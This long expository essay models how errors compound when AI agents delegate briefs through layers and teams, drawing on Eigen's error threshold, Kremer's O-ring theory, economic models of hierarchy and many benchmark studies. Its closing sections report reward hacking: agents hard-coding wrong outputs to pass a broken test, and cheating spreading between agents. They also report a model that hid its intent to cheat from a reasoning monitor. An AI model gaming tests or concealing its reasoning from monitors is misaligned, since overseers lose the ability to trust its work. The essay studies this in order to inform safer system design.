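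The tests developers use may provide very little selection. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI judge, the now old GPT-4o, with a program that checked answers to prompts containing ten instructions. The program found that 21.3% of the answers followed all ten, but the judge passed 65.7%. The judge must therefore have passed at least 56% of the faulty answers, so s was at most 1.8.

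Showing the judge less text can help it catch faulty responses. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, had people label 305 requirement-response pairs, then asked a language model whether each response met its requirement. When the judge saw the whole document, it passed 68 of the 78 faulty responses. When it saw only the part the requirement applied to, it passed 45 of them and still passed 221 of the 227 good ones. In Eigen's terms, s rose from about 1.1 to 1.7.

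With s = 1.7, the 50-item brief would survive five layers only about 20% of the time. False alarms also add up, so the better judge would reject about three-quarters of flawless drafts if it checked all 50 items separately and its false alarms were independent. Items such as amounts, dates and fixed phrases are better left to a program, which can check them exactly.

A layer could also select from several drafts. If drafts of the 50-item brief failed independently, at least one of five would be intact 99% of the time, though the layer would still have to recognise the intact one. But drafts by the same model tend to repeat the same mistake. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave three models five attempts at tasks with many constraints. Taking the best attempt raised success by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, whereas independent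 attempts would have raised it by 51 to 54. Five attempts let a model handle only one or two more constraints.

### Unequal items and harmless rewording

Eigen's threshold, as *Quasispecies Made Simple* restates it, treats all mutants as equally unfit. But losing a formatting preference harms a brief much less than losing the rule on refunds, so it makes sense to count only the items whose loss would ruin the work. If five of the 50 items are critical, all five survive five layers 78% of the time at a fidelity of 0.99.

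Rewording also does less damage than changing a symbol does in Eigen's basic model. A closer parallel is RNA molecules with different sequences that fold into the same shape. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* gives all such sequences the same high fitness, so the shape can persist after the exact sequence has changed. If 90% of changes are harmless, the effective error rate is a tenth of the actual rate, and the length limit grows tenfold.

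That gain is already included if f measures preserved meaning rather than wording. The gain can also be misleading, because rewordings that each look harmless can together change the meaning, as they did with the director's rule on refunds.

### Whether accuracy per item stays constant

Eigen's model assumes that a symbol is as easy to copy in a long sequence as in a short one, but most of the evidence on language models suggests that accuracy per item falls as the number of items rises. This evidence comes from tests of following instructions, which is usually harder than copying them, so the pattern is more relevant to a relay than the measured rates are.

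Vasileva tested 15 models on short writing tasks with 1 to 12 simultaneous constraints, all of which programs could check. The average success rate per constraint fitted

72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

where k is the number of constraints. At eight constraints, models satisfied about 41% of them on average but satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of tasks.

Failures on different constraints within a response were only weakly correlated, but multiplying the average rate still underestimates complete successes. Raising 41% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, while the measured rate was 5.7%. The average combines strong models with very weak ones, and the strong ones account for most of the complete successes. The factor for each added constraint ranged from 0.721 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 0.977 for Claude 4.7 Opus, though DeepSeek's rose to 0.877 with a larger output limit.

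Structural constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs, lost accuracy twice as fast as constraints on words. Including a required word was one of the most robust constraints, met 98% of the time when it was the only one and 80% of the time on average across all loads. Copying an item into a brief is probably more like including a required word than like producing an exact number of paragraphs.

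The decline is clearer with longer lists. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave models 10 to 160 rules for writing an essay and recorded how often they followed every rule. If accuracy per rule were constant, the success rate at 20 rules would be the square of the rate at 10.

| Model | 10 rules, measured | 20 rules, predicted / measured | 40 rules, predicted / measured | 80 rules, predicted / measured |
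|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 88% / 75% | 77% / 24% | 60% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku | 85% | 72% / 59% | 52% / 12% | 27% / 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% / 35% | 12% / 9% | 1% / 1% |

For Sonnet 5, the results imply about 99.4% accuracy per rule at 10 rules and 96.5% at 40. Qwen 27B seems to match the constant rate, but the mix of rules hides some decline in its accuracy. Every list contained the same five difficult rules, and the added ones only required or banned particular words. If accuracy on each kind of rule had stayed constant, success should have fallen more slowly than the constant rate predicts. But all the rules had to fit into one short essay, so some of the extra failures may come from crowding, which wouldn't affect a list of requirements.

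Experiments by Goldstein and colleagues suggest that crowding constraints onto the same text matters a lot. They gave models up to 80 constraints on a document, each tied to a particular section. Adding constraints elsewhere in the document lowered a section's score by only about 0.4% to 1.7% per step for the leading models, but by 5.5% for the small GPT-5 nano. GPT-5.5 still scored 0.91 on the longest and densest of these tasks, but about 0.71 when far fewer constraints applied to the whole text.

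Those whole-text tasks may be harder partly because the software that generated them didn't check every constraint for conflicts with the others. Still, the comparison suggests organising a long brief by the part of the job each item concerns. Items that apply everywhere, such as the director's condition on waiting times, need the most attention.

Studies disagree about where accuracy starts to fall. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found a distinct drop for nearly all models above 15 constraints. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews IFScale, a study in which 20 models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. Some reasoning models were almost flawless up to a threshold and then declined quickly, while other models declined steadily or exponentially. With all 500 words, the best model included 68%. Those models date from 2025, but *ComplexIF* (2026),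 which evaluated 14 models on constraints added over several turns of conversation, still describes its benchmark as far from solved.

If fidelity per item falls as a brief gets longer, long briefs survive copying much less often than Eigen's formula predicts. Suppose fidelity is 0.99 for a single item and each further item multiplies it by 0.999. Each item in a 50-item brief then has a fidelity of 0.943, and the whole brief survives one restatement 5% of the time, compared with 61% if fidelity stayed at 0.99. If the same items were split into five briefs of ten, all five would survive 39% of the time. Splitting the brief would make no difference if fidelity were constant.

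Kutomanov proposes measuring the number of rules at which accuracy falls to a chosen level. When GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, had to replace words according to a list, its accuracy fell to 95% at about 37 or 38 rules. An engineer could take this measurement for a relay by having one layer restate briefs of 10, 20, 40 and 80 items and scoring each item. Extrapolation is safer when it goes only slightly beyond the measured range. Harada and colleagues used data on up to nine instructions to predict the success rate with ten, and their predictions were off by about 3 percentage points on average.

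### Shorter briefs, verbatim attachments and repetition

For 50 items at a constant fidelity of 0.99, the options compare as follows over five layers:

| Arrangement | Chance that every needed item arrives intact |
|---|---|
| Each layer restates all 50 items | 8% |
| Each layer restates only the 20 items that the subtask needs | 37% |
| Each layer restates two copies of all 50 items, and copies fail independently | 89% |
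| Each layer passes on one attachment with all 50 items | 95% |

Shortening a brief helps only if the discarded items are irrelevant to the subtask. If a layer drops the rule on refunds when the subtask needs it, that layer has introduced the kind of error that a shorter brief should prevent. Shortening also makes each remaining item easier to handle, an advantage that the table leaves out.

A verbatim attachment reduces 50 chances of error to one, the chance that a layer fails to pass it on. Software that attaches the text automatically removes that chance too. But the agent at the bottom still has to follow all 50 items. In Eliav's test, Claude Sonnet 5 received its 40 rules word for word and followed all of them only 24% of the time. A good compromise is to attach the full specification and have the brief point to the items that matter for the subtask.

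The figure for repetition is the least reliable. A layer told to be concise will probably merge the two copies of an item, leaving only one for later layers. Writing every item twice also doubles the length of the brief. There is more evidence that repetition helps an agent follow requirements it has already received. In one study that Kutomanov reviews, repeating all the requirements at the end of a long conversation raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points on average. In another, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%.

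A shorter form of redundancy is to state how many requirements the brief contains. If the director states at the start of the order that it has 50, a layer that receives 49 can tell that something is missing and ask for the original. The count doesn't show which requirement is missing, or whether the meaning of one has changed.

Rewriting a long list of instructions to make it clearer is a riskier remedy. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), a language model rewrote sets of up to 20 instructions before another call carried them out. This helped weak models considerably, but it made little difference to strong ones or made their results worse. In a relay of strong models, a layer that only rewrites the brief for clarity therefore adds another chance of error for little or no benefit.

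## Combining errors when a task branches

So far each layer has passed its brief to a single agent. Real systems often split the work among several agents, so briefs go down a tree and results come back up. Every path down the tree is still a chain, so the earlier formulas apply to it. On the way up, though, an agent has to combine several results, and the harm from one error depends on how the agent combines them.

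Suppose the last layer of the director's chain briefs ten agents, each handling a tenth of the customers. Their savings add up, so an agent that saves too much can make up for one that saves too little. But a single agent that refuses refunds breaks the rule on refunds, even if the other nine follow it.

### When every part has to be right

If a task has N parts, each succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole, then the whole succeeds with probability

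p^N

With p = 0.95 and ten parts, pᴺ is about 60%. The formula has the same form as fⁿ, but N is the number of parts done in parallel, while n is the number of layers.

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used this rule to explain differences in wages and wealth. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because one type of component, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer's production function is

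expected output = k^α · (q₁ · q₂ · … · q_N) · N · B

where k is capital, α sets how much capital matters, and B is the output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. Each q is a worker's skill, defined as the share of the product's value that remains on average after that worker's task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who ruins one product in twenty or someone who always takes 5% off the value. Ten such workers deliver 60% of the maximum on average in both cases. But in one case 40% of the products are worthless, and in the other every product has lost 40% of its value.

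In this function, quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't stand in for a good one. This assumption is often too strict for AI agents, because a second attempt is easy to make. If a test reliably recognises good results, two independent attempts at each part raise p from 0.95 to 0.9975, and the chance that all ten parts are right from 60% to 98%. Without such a test, the agent above has two results and no reliable way to choose between them.

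Because the skills multiply, improving one part is worth more when the others are good. Kremer concludes that firms will group workers of similar skill. Suppose two jobs have two parts each, and there are four agents, two with p = 0.99 and two with p = 0.80. Putting the strong agents on the same job completes 1.62 jobs on average, compared with 1.58 if each job gets one strong and one weak agent.

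Kremer also considers work done in stages, where workers can spot a defective item and stop working on it. The best workers then belong in the last stages, because a late mistake ruins more finished work. This applies to results passed up the tree, but it is a poor guide to staffing the layers that write briefs, because an unnoticed error near the top spoils all the work below it.

### When results are averaged

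Several agents may instead answer the same question, such as how much a new refund process would save, and the agent above them averages the answers. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the average is 1/√N of one agent's. Agents that run on similar models usually have correlated errors. For a correlation of ρ between every pair, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, give the variance of the average as

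σ² · (1 + (N − 1)·ρ) / N

As N grows, this approaches ρσ², so the typical error never falls below √ρ times that of one agent.

| Number of agents or parts | Error of the average, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | Chance that all parts are right, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 3 | 58% | 63% | 73% | 86% |
| 10 | 32% | 44% | 61% | 60% |
| 100 | 10% | 33% | 55% | 0.6% |

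When agents' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, ten agents are worth only as much as 2.7 independent ones. But when every part has to be right, correlation usually helps, as it does in a chain. If all ten parts share one outcome 30% of the time and otherwise fail independently, the chance that all ten are right rises from 60% to 70%.

In a delegation tree, agents also share any errors introduced into the brief before it branched. Suppose ten agents sit five restatements below the director, with σ = 1 and no correction. If they share the first four restatements and each receives a separate fifth, averaging their results reduces the typical random error only from 2.24 to 2.02. Ten separate chains from the director would reduce it to 0.71, but would require 50 restatements instead of 14. Neither arrangement removes the average deviation of 1.0 caused by bias.

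An error that reaches every agent, such as a distorted brief sent to all subagents, can do much more damage than an error that reaches only one. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents questions that require several documents to answer, and planted errors in either the input all the agents shared or the input of one agent. Averaged over six team structures, shared errors lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while errors in one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4. The largest of the three models was the most accurate without errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was shared.

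Yu and colleagues also measured how strongly each agent passed errors on and multiplied these values along the paths through the team, which generalises the contraction factor λ to a network. The method was good at ranking conditions by their sensitivity to errors, with a correlation of about 0.84 between predicted and measured rankings. It predicted the size of the errors only slightly better than a direct fit, so it is more useful for finding the weak point of a tree than for forecasting its error rate.

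Averaging in several tiers adds noise, because each message up the tree can distort a result. If each agent averages b messages and each message adds noise with variance s², Liu and colleagues find that the variance approaches s² / ((b − 1)(1 − ρ)) as the tree gets deeper. With s = 1, b = 5 and ρ = 0.3, the typical error approaches 0.60. If the agents at the bottom are more accurate than that, extra tiers make the answer worse. A single agent that reads all the results is better as long as they fit in its context window.

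### Telling which rule a task follows

The most direct test is to replace one agent's result with a known wrong one and see how the final result changes. If the whole task fails, the model in which every part must be right applies, at least to that position. If the final result moves by about 1/N of the planted error, the system is averaging. If nothing changes, the agent above either caught the error or never used the result, and it should be possible to tell which from its log. The test has to be repeated for each position because some parts may matter more than others.

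Some designs have no part that the whole depends on. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes agents that publish findings to a shared store and have no assigned jobs. Adding an agent that failed at every step left the score of seven healthy agents unchanged at 19.4%.

Many tasks fall between the two rules. For ten parts with p = 0.95:

| How the parts combine | Chance of success |
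|---|---|
| All ten have to be right | 60% |
| Only three are critical | 86% |
| All ten have to be right, and a checker fixes 80% of errors | 90% |
| All ten have to be right, and three agents vote on each, with independent errors | 93% |
| The same vote, but the three share one outcome 30% of the time | 82% |

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that splitting a task into N unchecked parts multiplies the probability of failure by at most N. Here the probability rises eightfold, from 5% to 40%. With the checker it rises only to about 10%.

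When agents are barely better than chance, a majority of three independent votes multiplies their advantage by 1.5, or by 1.35 if the voters share one outcome 30% of the time. Messages that arrive with the vote reversed reduce the advantage again. In the model by Liu and colleagues, a deep tree of votes with this 30% sharing therefore amplifies a weak signal only if fewer than about 13% of messages are reversed. Above that rate, each tier brings the result closer to chance.

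### How many findings reach the top

Research tasks often fit neither rule, because the answer gets better with every relevant finding and no single one is essential. He models how many findings survive the trip up the tree. Suppose the agents at the bottom make N findings, and an agent that receives b items keeps each one with probability

r(b) = C · b^(−δ)

C is the chance of keeping an item that arrives alone, and δ describes how much crowding lowers that chance. If one agent takes in all N findings, it keeps C·N^(1−δ) of them. In a tree with k tiers, each agent receives b = N^(1/k) items, and each finding has to survive k summaries. It does so with probability (C·b^(−δ))^k = C^k·N^(−δ), so the number that reaches the root, the agent at the top, is

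C^k · N^(1−δ)

Crowding has the same effect in every tree. Smaller contexts help each agent, but the findings pass through more agents, and the two effects cancel exactly. Each extra tier still contributes a factor of C.

He estimated both constants from 600 recorded runs of a research agent that searched the web and chose which pages to read. Across 98,768 links, those that appeared when more links were already in the context were less likely ever to be used, even among links with a similar number of later chances to be used, which gave δ = 0.34 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.38). For C, He checked whether the agent's next turn mentioned each result of a search. Of the 16,082 searches, 550 returned only one result, and the agent mentioned that result 57.1% of the time, so C = 0.571.

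An agent should ignore an irrelevant search result, but doing so counts as a loss in this measurement, so the estimate is conservative, as he acknowledges. A report that an orchestrator has asked for is more likely to be relevant, so its C may be much higher. The power law isn't exact either. Agents immediately mentioned about a third of the results whether a search returned 5 or 41, and crowding had a stronger effect only later, as the context filled up.

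Extra tiers can increase the number of findings delivered if agents keep almost everything up to some limit and lose much more beyond it. If every agent keeps every finding when given up to ten, two tiers deliver all 100, while a single agent that receives 100 may lose most of them. He advises giving each agent as many items as it can summarise almost without loss.

Even under the power law, two or three tiers can be best because they protect the root. A subagent's context disappears when it finishes, but a wrong item in the root's context stays there for the rest of the task. If each item has a probability ε of being wrong, the root stays clean with probability (1 − ε)^(N^(1/k)). For 100 findings and ε = 0.02:

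| Tiers | Findings that reach the root | Chance of a clean root | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 13% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 82% | 5.6 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 91% | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 94% | 2.1 |

Two tiers give the highest product. The best number of tiers rises slowly with the number of findings, to three for 10,000 findings and four for a million. Subagents misunderstand roughly one brief in sixteen. Including these errors lowers the factor per tier from 0.571 to 0.536 but doesn't change the best number of tiers in any of these cases.

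The case for depth depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that one wrong item counts as total failure, which He considers too harsh. The second is that a summary of ten findings is as likely to be wrong as a single finding. If any wrong finding made the summary containing it wrong, the root would be free of errors only 13% of the time with two tiers, no better than with one.

Under the formula for findings and clean roots, 70.1% of 7,244 recorded coding sessions should use at least two tiers, but only 7.8% delegated anything. The prediction comes closer when token use replaces the clean-root term. A single agent rereads its growing context at every step, so a two-tier tree can investigate more with the same number of tokens. By this calculation, two tiers deliver more than a single tier does above about 403 findings. The model then predicts that between 0.7% and 11.3% of sessions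 should delegate, depending on the values chosen. That range includes the observed rate but is too wide to confirm the model.

He also notes that the model uses the same C for every tier, although a subagent's report differs in kind from a search result, and that it assumes findings survive independently, while real summaries drop related findings together. He adds that the crowding data come from one agent design and that the cost calculation leaves out waiting time and output tokens.

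### Experiments with team structures

Whether a team helps seems to depend more on the task than on the number of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models and similar computing budgets. On financial analysis, an orchestrator with subagents raised the average score by 80.8%, from 0.349 to 0.631. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, independent agents lowered the average score by 70%, from 0.568 to 0.170. Across all benchmarks and team structures, the average change was −0.3%.

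The recorded runs suggest why. In the financial task, separate agents could research regulation, company filings and operations at the same time. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted a wall in three steps, each depending on the one before. The team of agents assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the agent doing the crafting had instant access to both.

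The study is often cited for its figures on error amplification, which are easy to misread:

| Structure | Average success | Failure rate relative to one agent | Error amplification in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, outputs joined together | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator with subagents | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
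| Orchestrator, with some contact between subagents | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The last column estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the logs. It doesn't mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often as a single agent, which would be impossible because a single agent already fails more than half the time. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at only about 1.1 to 1.3, and the amplification figure didn't significantly predict performance once they controlled for other factors. The poor result for independent agents is also weak evidence about averaging or voting, because the system joined their outputs without comparing them.

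Kim and colleagues also proposed a rule that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and do harm when it succeeds more often. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But the effect behind it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for having only six benchmarks.

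The rule did worse in customer service, the director's own field. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran about 7,950 simulated conversations with customers of airlines, shops and telephone companies. They compared a single agent with a team of an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy adviser, under a shared limit on output tokens. In the main analysis, the team's success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average than the single agent's. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, the team's rate was 13 and 22 points lower. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

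Part of the loss may come from a fault in this team's design. The orchestrator never saw the specifications of the database tools, and when it ordered changes to records, the database agent departed from the written order about three-quarters of the time. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but didn't run the full experiment with it. So the result is weak evidence against teams in general, but a good example of what happens when an agent writes briefs for work it can't see.

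*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent that keeps everything in one context with a team that passes on summaries, using the same subtasks for both. In 18 comparisons, the team did better when the summaries kept nearly everything the next agent needed, especially with weaker models. This advantage shrank or reversed when the summaries lost needed details, especially with stronger models. Short summaries help weak models by removing irrelevant text, a benefit that He's count of surviving findings doesn't measure. Strong models handle long contexts better, so they gain less from summaries and lose more when a detail is missing.

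Letting agents see finished work instead of a plan can improve a team. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared a coordinator that assigned every role with a fixed sequence in which each agent read all the earlier results and chose its own role. With 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an AI judge scored the sequence at 0.875 and the coordinator at 0.767. Two other models showed gains of about 12%. In a separate test, however, GLM-5 did better with fixed roles than when agents chose their own. The experiment compared teams only with each other, so it doesn't show that either arrangement beats a single agent.

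Two-way communication lets errors circulate. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models agents that pick up errors from their neighbours at one rate and drop them at another. Errors spread at first if the pick-up rate, multiplied by a measure of how connected the team is, exceeds the drop rate. If all links are equally strong, that measure is 4 for five agents that all talk to each other and 2 for an orchestrator that exchanges messages with four subagents. It is zero for a tree in which messages travel only downwards, because an error at the top can reach every agent below but can't return and reinforce itself.

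A strong orchestrator doesn't make up for weak subagents. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on a web-browsing benchmark, teams with strong subagents and a weak orchestrator did better than the reverse in all three model families. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) likewise found that harm came from using a weaker subagent, not from delegation itself.

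## Allowing for layers with interests of their own

A misreading or a habit of simplifying is the same size whether or not anyone checks the brief. This no longer holds when a layer gains from altering the brief in a particular way. Suppose a developer scores the third layer of the director's chain on savings alone. That layer has a reason to push the brief towards saving and none to push it the other way, so its errors don't cancel. It also has a reason to distort the brief less when a check is likely, and to prefer changes that a check would miss.

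*A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) assumes that officials pursue their own interests at least part of the time, and concludes that they interpret orders to benefit themselves, their section or a policy they favour. Under many common conditions, distortions become "cumulative rather than self-correcting" as the number of levels rises, until much of the work at the bottom may have nothing to do with the goals at the top. Downs considered this consistent with recent work by Gordon Tullock and other political theorists. The paper presents its claims as a list of hypotheses, without a formula or data.

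The direction of the distortion depends on the official's motives. Downs's "climbers" want power, income and prestige, "conservers" want security and resist change, and "zealots" pursue one narrow policy. If neighbouring layers have different interests, their distortions partly cancel, as noise does, but layers that share a reward all distort in the same direction.

Downs also defended duplicate channels and ways to bypass the middle of a hierarchy, even though they look wasteful. Without them, the people at the top can't tell how much the official channel distorts information.

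### Effort that depends on monitoring

Williamson treated the control lost at each level as fixed. Calvo and Wellisz made it depend on employees' choices, and found that it limits the size of a firm only if employees know when someone is watching them. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, explains the mechanism. Employees choose what share of the week to work. A supervisor who checks pays only for the time worked, and without a check the employee gets full pay. If a check has probability p, the employee weighs

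p × (value of pay for time worked) + (1 − p) × (value of full pay) − (cost of effort)

A higher chance p of being checked makes idleness riskier, so the employee works more. An owner who supervises everyone personally can't expand far, because each new worker lowers p for all the others. Hiring supervisors solves this if they face random checks too. The owner can then set the same pay, p and number of subordinates at every level, and people will work equally hard however many levels there are.

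If employees can foresee the checks, they work only while someone watches. Each hour of work then requires an hour of supervision, which requires another hour from the level above, and so on up to the owner, whose time is limited.

For example, suppose an owner watches five supervisors full time, and everyone below the owner has four subordinates. Suppose also that random checks covering 20% of a person's time are enough to get 80% effort.

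| Level below the owner | People | Weeks of work done per week, random checks | Weeks of work done per week, foreseen checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 1 |
| 3 | 80 | 64 | 1 |

For AI agents, the equivalent question is whether a layer can tell which briefs someone will check. If it can, good results on the checked briefs are poor evidence about the unchecked ones.

Supervisors in this model only supervise, whereas a layer in a delegation chain also writes the brief. A careless layer therefore damages the work below it even if every later layer does its best. Yingyi Qian's 1994 model is closer to a delegation chain because it multiplies the firm's revenue by the effort at every level, much as fⁿ multiplies fidelities. According to Mookherjee, firm size has a limit in Qian's model if full effort is impossibly demanding, but not if people either work fully or not at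 all. Mookherjee objects that the model doesn't explain why a supervisor's effort should affect revenue directly. In a delegation chain, a layer's effort affects the result directly because the layer writes the brief that the next one works from.

Both models assume that supervisors report honestly. Jean Tirole's 1986 model, which Mookherjee also describes, drops this assumption. A supervisor may find proof that a worker had an easy job, and the worker can pay the supervisor to suppress it. The owner's best response is to reward the supervisor for producing evidence and to reduce what the worker gains if the supervisor suppresses it.

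A checking agent that shares a score with the layer it checks has a similar reason to keep quiet about errors. But an AI checker can also raise false objections, unlike the supervisors in Tirole's model, who can't invent evidence. A developer who rewards a checker for finding errors should therefore also penalise it for false alarms.

### Relays that prefer a different action

Economists call communication *cheap talk* if messages cost nothing, bind nobody and can't be verified. Many briefs come close to cheap talk. In *Hierarchical cheap talk* (2013), Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada study a chain in which every relay cares about the final action and may prefer a different one from the receiver. They look for equilibria, in which no participant can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In equilibria where nobody randomises, a more biased relay reduces what the chain can convey, the order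 of the relays makes no difference, and relays never improve on direct communication.

An example in the supplementary appendix (2011) helps explain why. The right action is a number between 0 and 1 that only the first sender knows, and the sender would like the receiver to choose a number 0.1 higher. The sender can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 0.3. The receiver then chooses the middle of that range, which is 0.65 if the number is above 0.3 and 0.15 if it is below.

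A relay passes on "below" only if it prefers the action 0.15 to the action 0.65. That holds if its bias is at most 0.25, half the distance between the two actions. A relay with a bias of 0.8 would always report "above", so its message would carry no information. But ten relays with a bias of 0.2 each would all pass the message on correctly.

In the director's chain, by contrast, ten layers with a bias of 0.2 move the brief by 2.0 on average. The results differ because participants in the cheap-talk model know one another's biases and allow for them, so a slight exaggeration gains nothing. When a layer takes its brief at face value, every exaggeration has its full effect, and the errors add up. Ambrus and colleagues accept that perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences may be unrealistic. The model still suggests that an order with a few widely separated options is harder to distort than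 a finely graded one.

These conclusions fail if relays randomise. Suppose the first sender has a bias of 0.3, too large for it to convey anything directly, and a relay has a bias of 0.1 in the opposite direction. By the appendix's formulas, the sender can now report honestly whether the number is above or below 0.2. The relay passes on every "below" but changes "above" to "below" 37.5% of the time. The receiver responds with 0.6 or 0.4, and because these are close together, the sender has less to gain by exaggerating. AI agents are unlikely to settle on exactly this behaviour unless someone designs them to.

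The appendix also supports Downs's case for duplicate channels. Two relays with a bias of 0.8 can convey the message if they report in parallel. If their reports disagree, the receiver chooses 0, which both relays dislike, so neither gains by lying alone. But both would gain by lying together, and two copies of one AI system with the same reward might do so without arranging it.

In *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion*, Mahzoon (2022) studies relays that can conceal information as it passes up to a decision-maker. When the decision has only two options, a few pivotal relays determine how much gets through, however many others there are. In both models, the preferences of particular relays can matter more than the length of the chain.

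### Combining mistakes with deliberate changes

Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2023), in *Rational Disagreement and the Fragility of Social Learning*, consider a receiver who tries to learn a yes-or-no fact from many separate chains. In the director's case, the fact could be whether the order contains a rule against refusing refunds. Each relay passes a message on with probability p. It changes "yes" to "no" at one rate and "no" to "yes" at another. The formulas use only the rates, so they apply whether the changes are mistakes or deliberate.

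Let M be 1 minus the sum of the two rates. After T relays, the share of surviving messages that say "yes" is higher by only M^T if the truth is "yes" than if it is "no". To learn the truth, the receiver needs many more chains than

1 / (p^T · M^(2T))

This is because n chains deliver about n·p^T messages. The truth changes the expected number of "yes" messages by n·p^T·M^T, while chance changes the number by about √(n·p^T). The first change is larger than the second only when n exceeds the threshold.

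Suppose relays lose the refund rule 10% of the time and invent it 3% of the time, so that M = 0.87, and no message disappears. The threshold is then about 4 chains for five relays, 16 for ten, 260 for 20, and 1.1 million for 50.

Even a huge number of chains doesn't help if the receiver is slightly unsure of the rates at which relays drop and invent the rule. After 50 relays, 23.15% of messages contain the rule if the director gave it, and 23.06% if not. If relays invented the rule 3.02% of the time instead of 3%, a rule the director never gave would appear in 23.17% of messages. The receiver therefore can't tell whether the rule is real or the relays invent rules slightly more often than expected. Jackson and colleagues prove that with any uncertainty about the ratio of the two rates, the amount the receiver can learn falls toward zero as the chains get longer, however many chains there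 are.

An earlier version, *Learning through the Grapevine* (2018), shows that the asymmetry between losing and inventing rules matters too. If relays do both equally often, a receiver can still learn from enough chains without knowing the exact rate. The paper models deliberate bias separately, by supposing that a share α of relays always pass on the message they prefer. A message then avoids all of them over t relays with probability (1 − α)^t, which has the same form as fⁿ, with f = 1 − α. Otherwise, the last biased relay determines the message, so a biased layer near the bottom overrides everything above it.

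The case for capping depth comes from *Learning through the grapevine and the impact of the breadth and depth* (2022), by the same three economists. Distant sources usually outnumber near ones, and their messages are less accurate. In one illustration, a receiver without a cap gets 58 true messages and 63 false ones. Blocking messages from four or more steps away leaves 22 true and 18 false, and nobody has to judge what any message says. The longest distance at which messages are still more often true than false, whatever the truth is, is

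T = log(½·(1 − R)) / log(M)

where R is the smaller rate divided by the larger. For rates of 10% and 3%, T is 7.5. The director's refund rule would still be in 52% of briefs after seven layers but in only 48% after eight. If the rates are equal, there is no limit.

This argument is weaker for delegation than it looks, because blocking distant messages helps a receiver who also has nearer sources, and an agent at the tenth layer may have only one brief. Giving agents access to the original objective, where they can read it, is a more direct remedy than a cap. The formula is still useful for estimating when a rule that is easier to lose than to invent will probably be missing.

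### What an AI layer could have an interest in

In these models, a layer has an interest if anything in its training or instructions favours a particular change to the brief, whether or not the layer wants anything in the human sense.

The most common source of a layer's own interests is probably a rewarded proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as passing an automated test. A layer trained on one may write briefs that lead to a passing score and neglect whatever the test doesn't cover. Roles are another source, since a layer told to cut costs will read an ambiguous refund rule differently from one told to keep customers. Downs described human "advocates" who judge proposals fairly within their own organisation but take its side against outsiders.

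Training could also give a model a goal that appears in none of its instructions. Such a goal would be harder to find, because changing the role or the score wouldn't remove it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites several studies in which cheating learned on some tasks spread to unrelated ones, though a general habit of cheating is weaker evidence of such a goal than consistent pursuit of a single goal would be.

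Penalties can make any of these interests harder to see. In one experiment that Vaid cites, developers added a monitor of a model's written reasoning to the training reward. Under strong training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention to cheat.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's behavior can also depend on what it sees other agents do. Vaid tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents running on six commercial models. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were told not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs. They could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed or by stopping to report the problem, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test.

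When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

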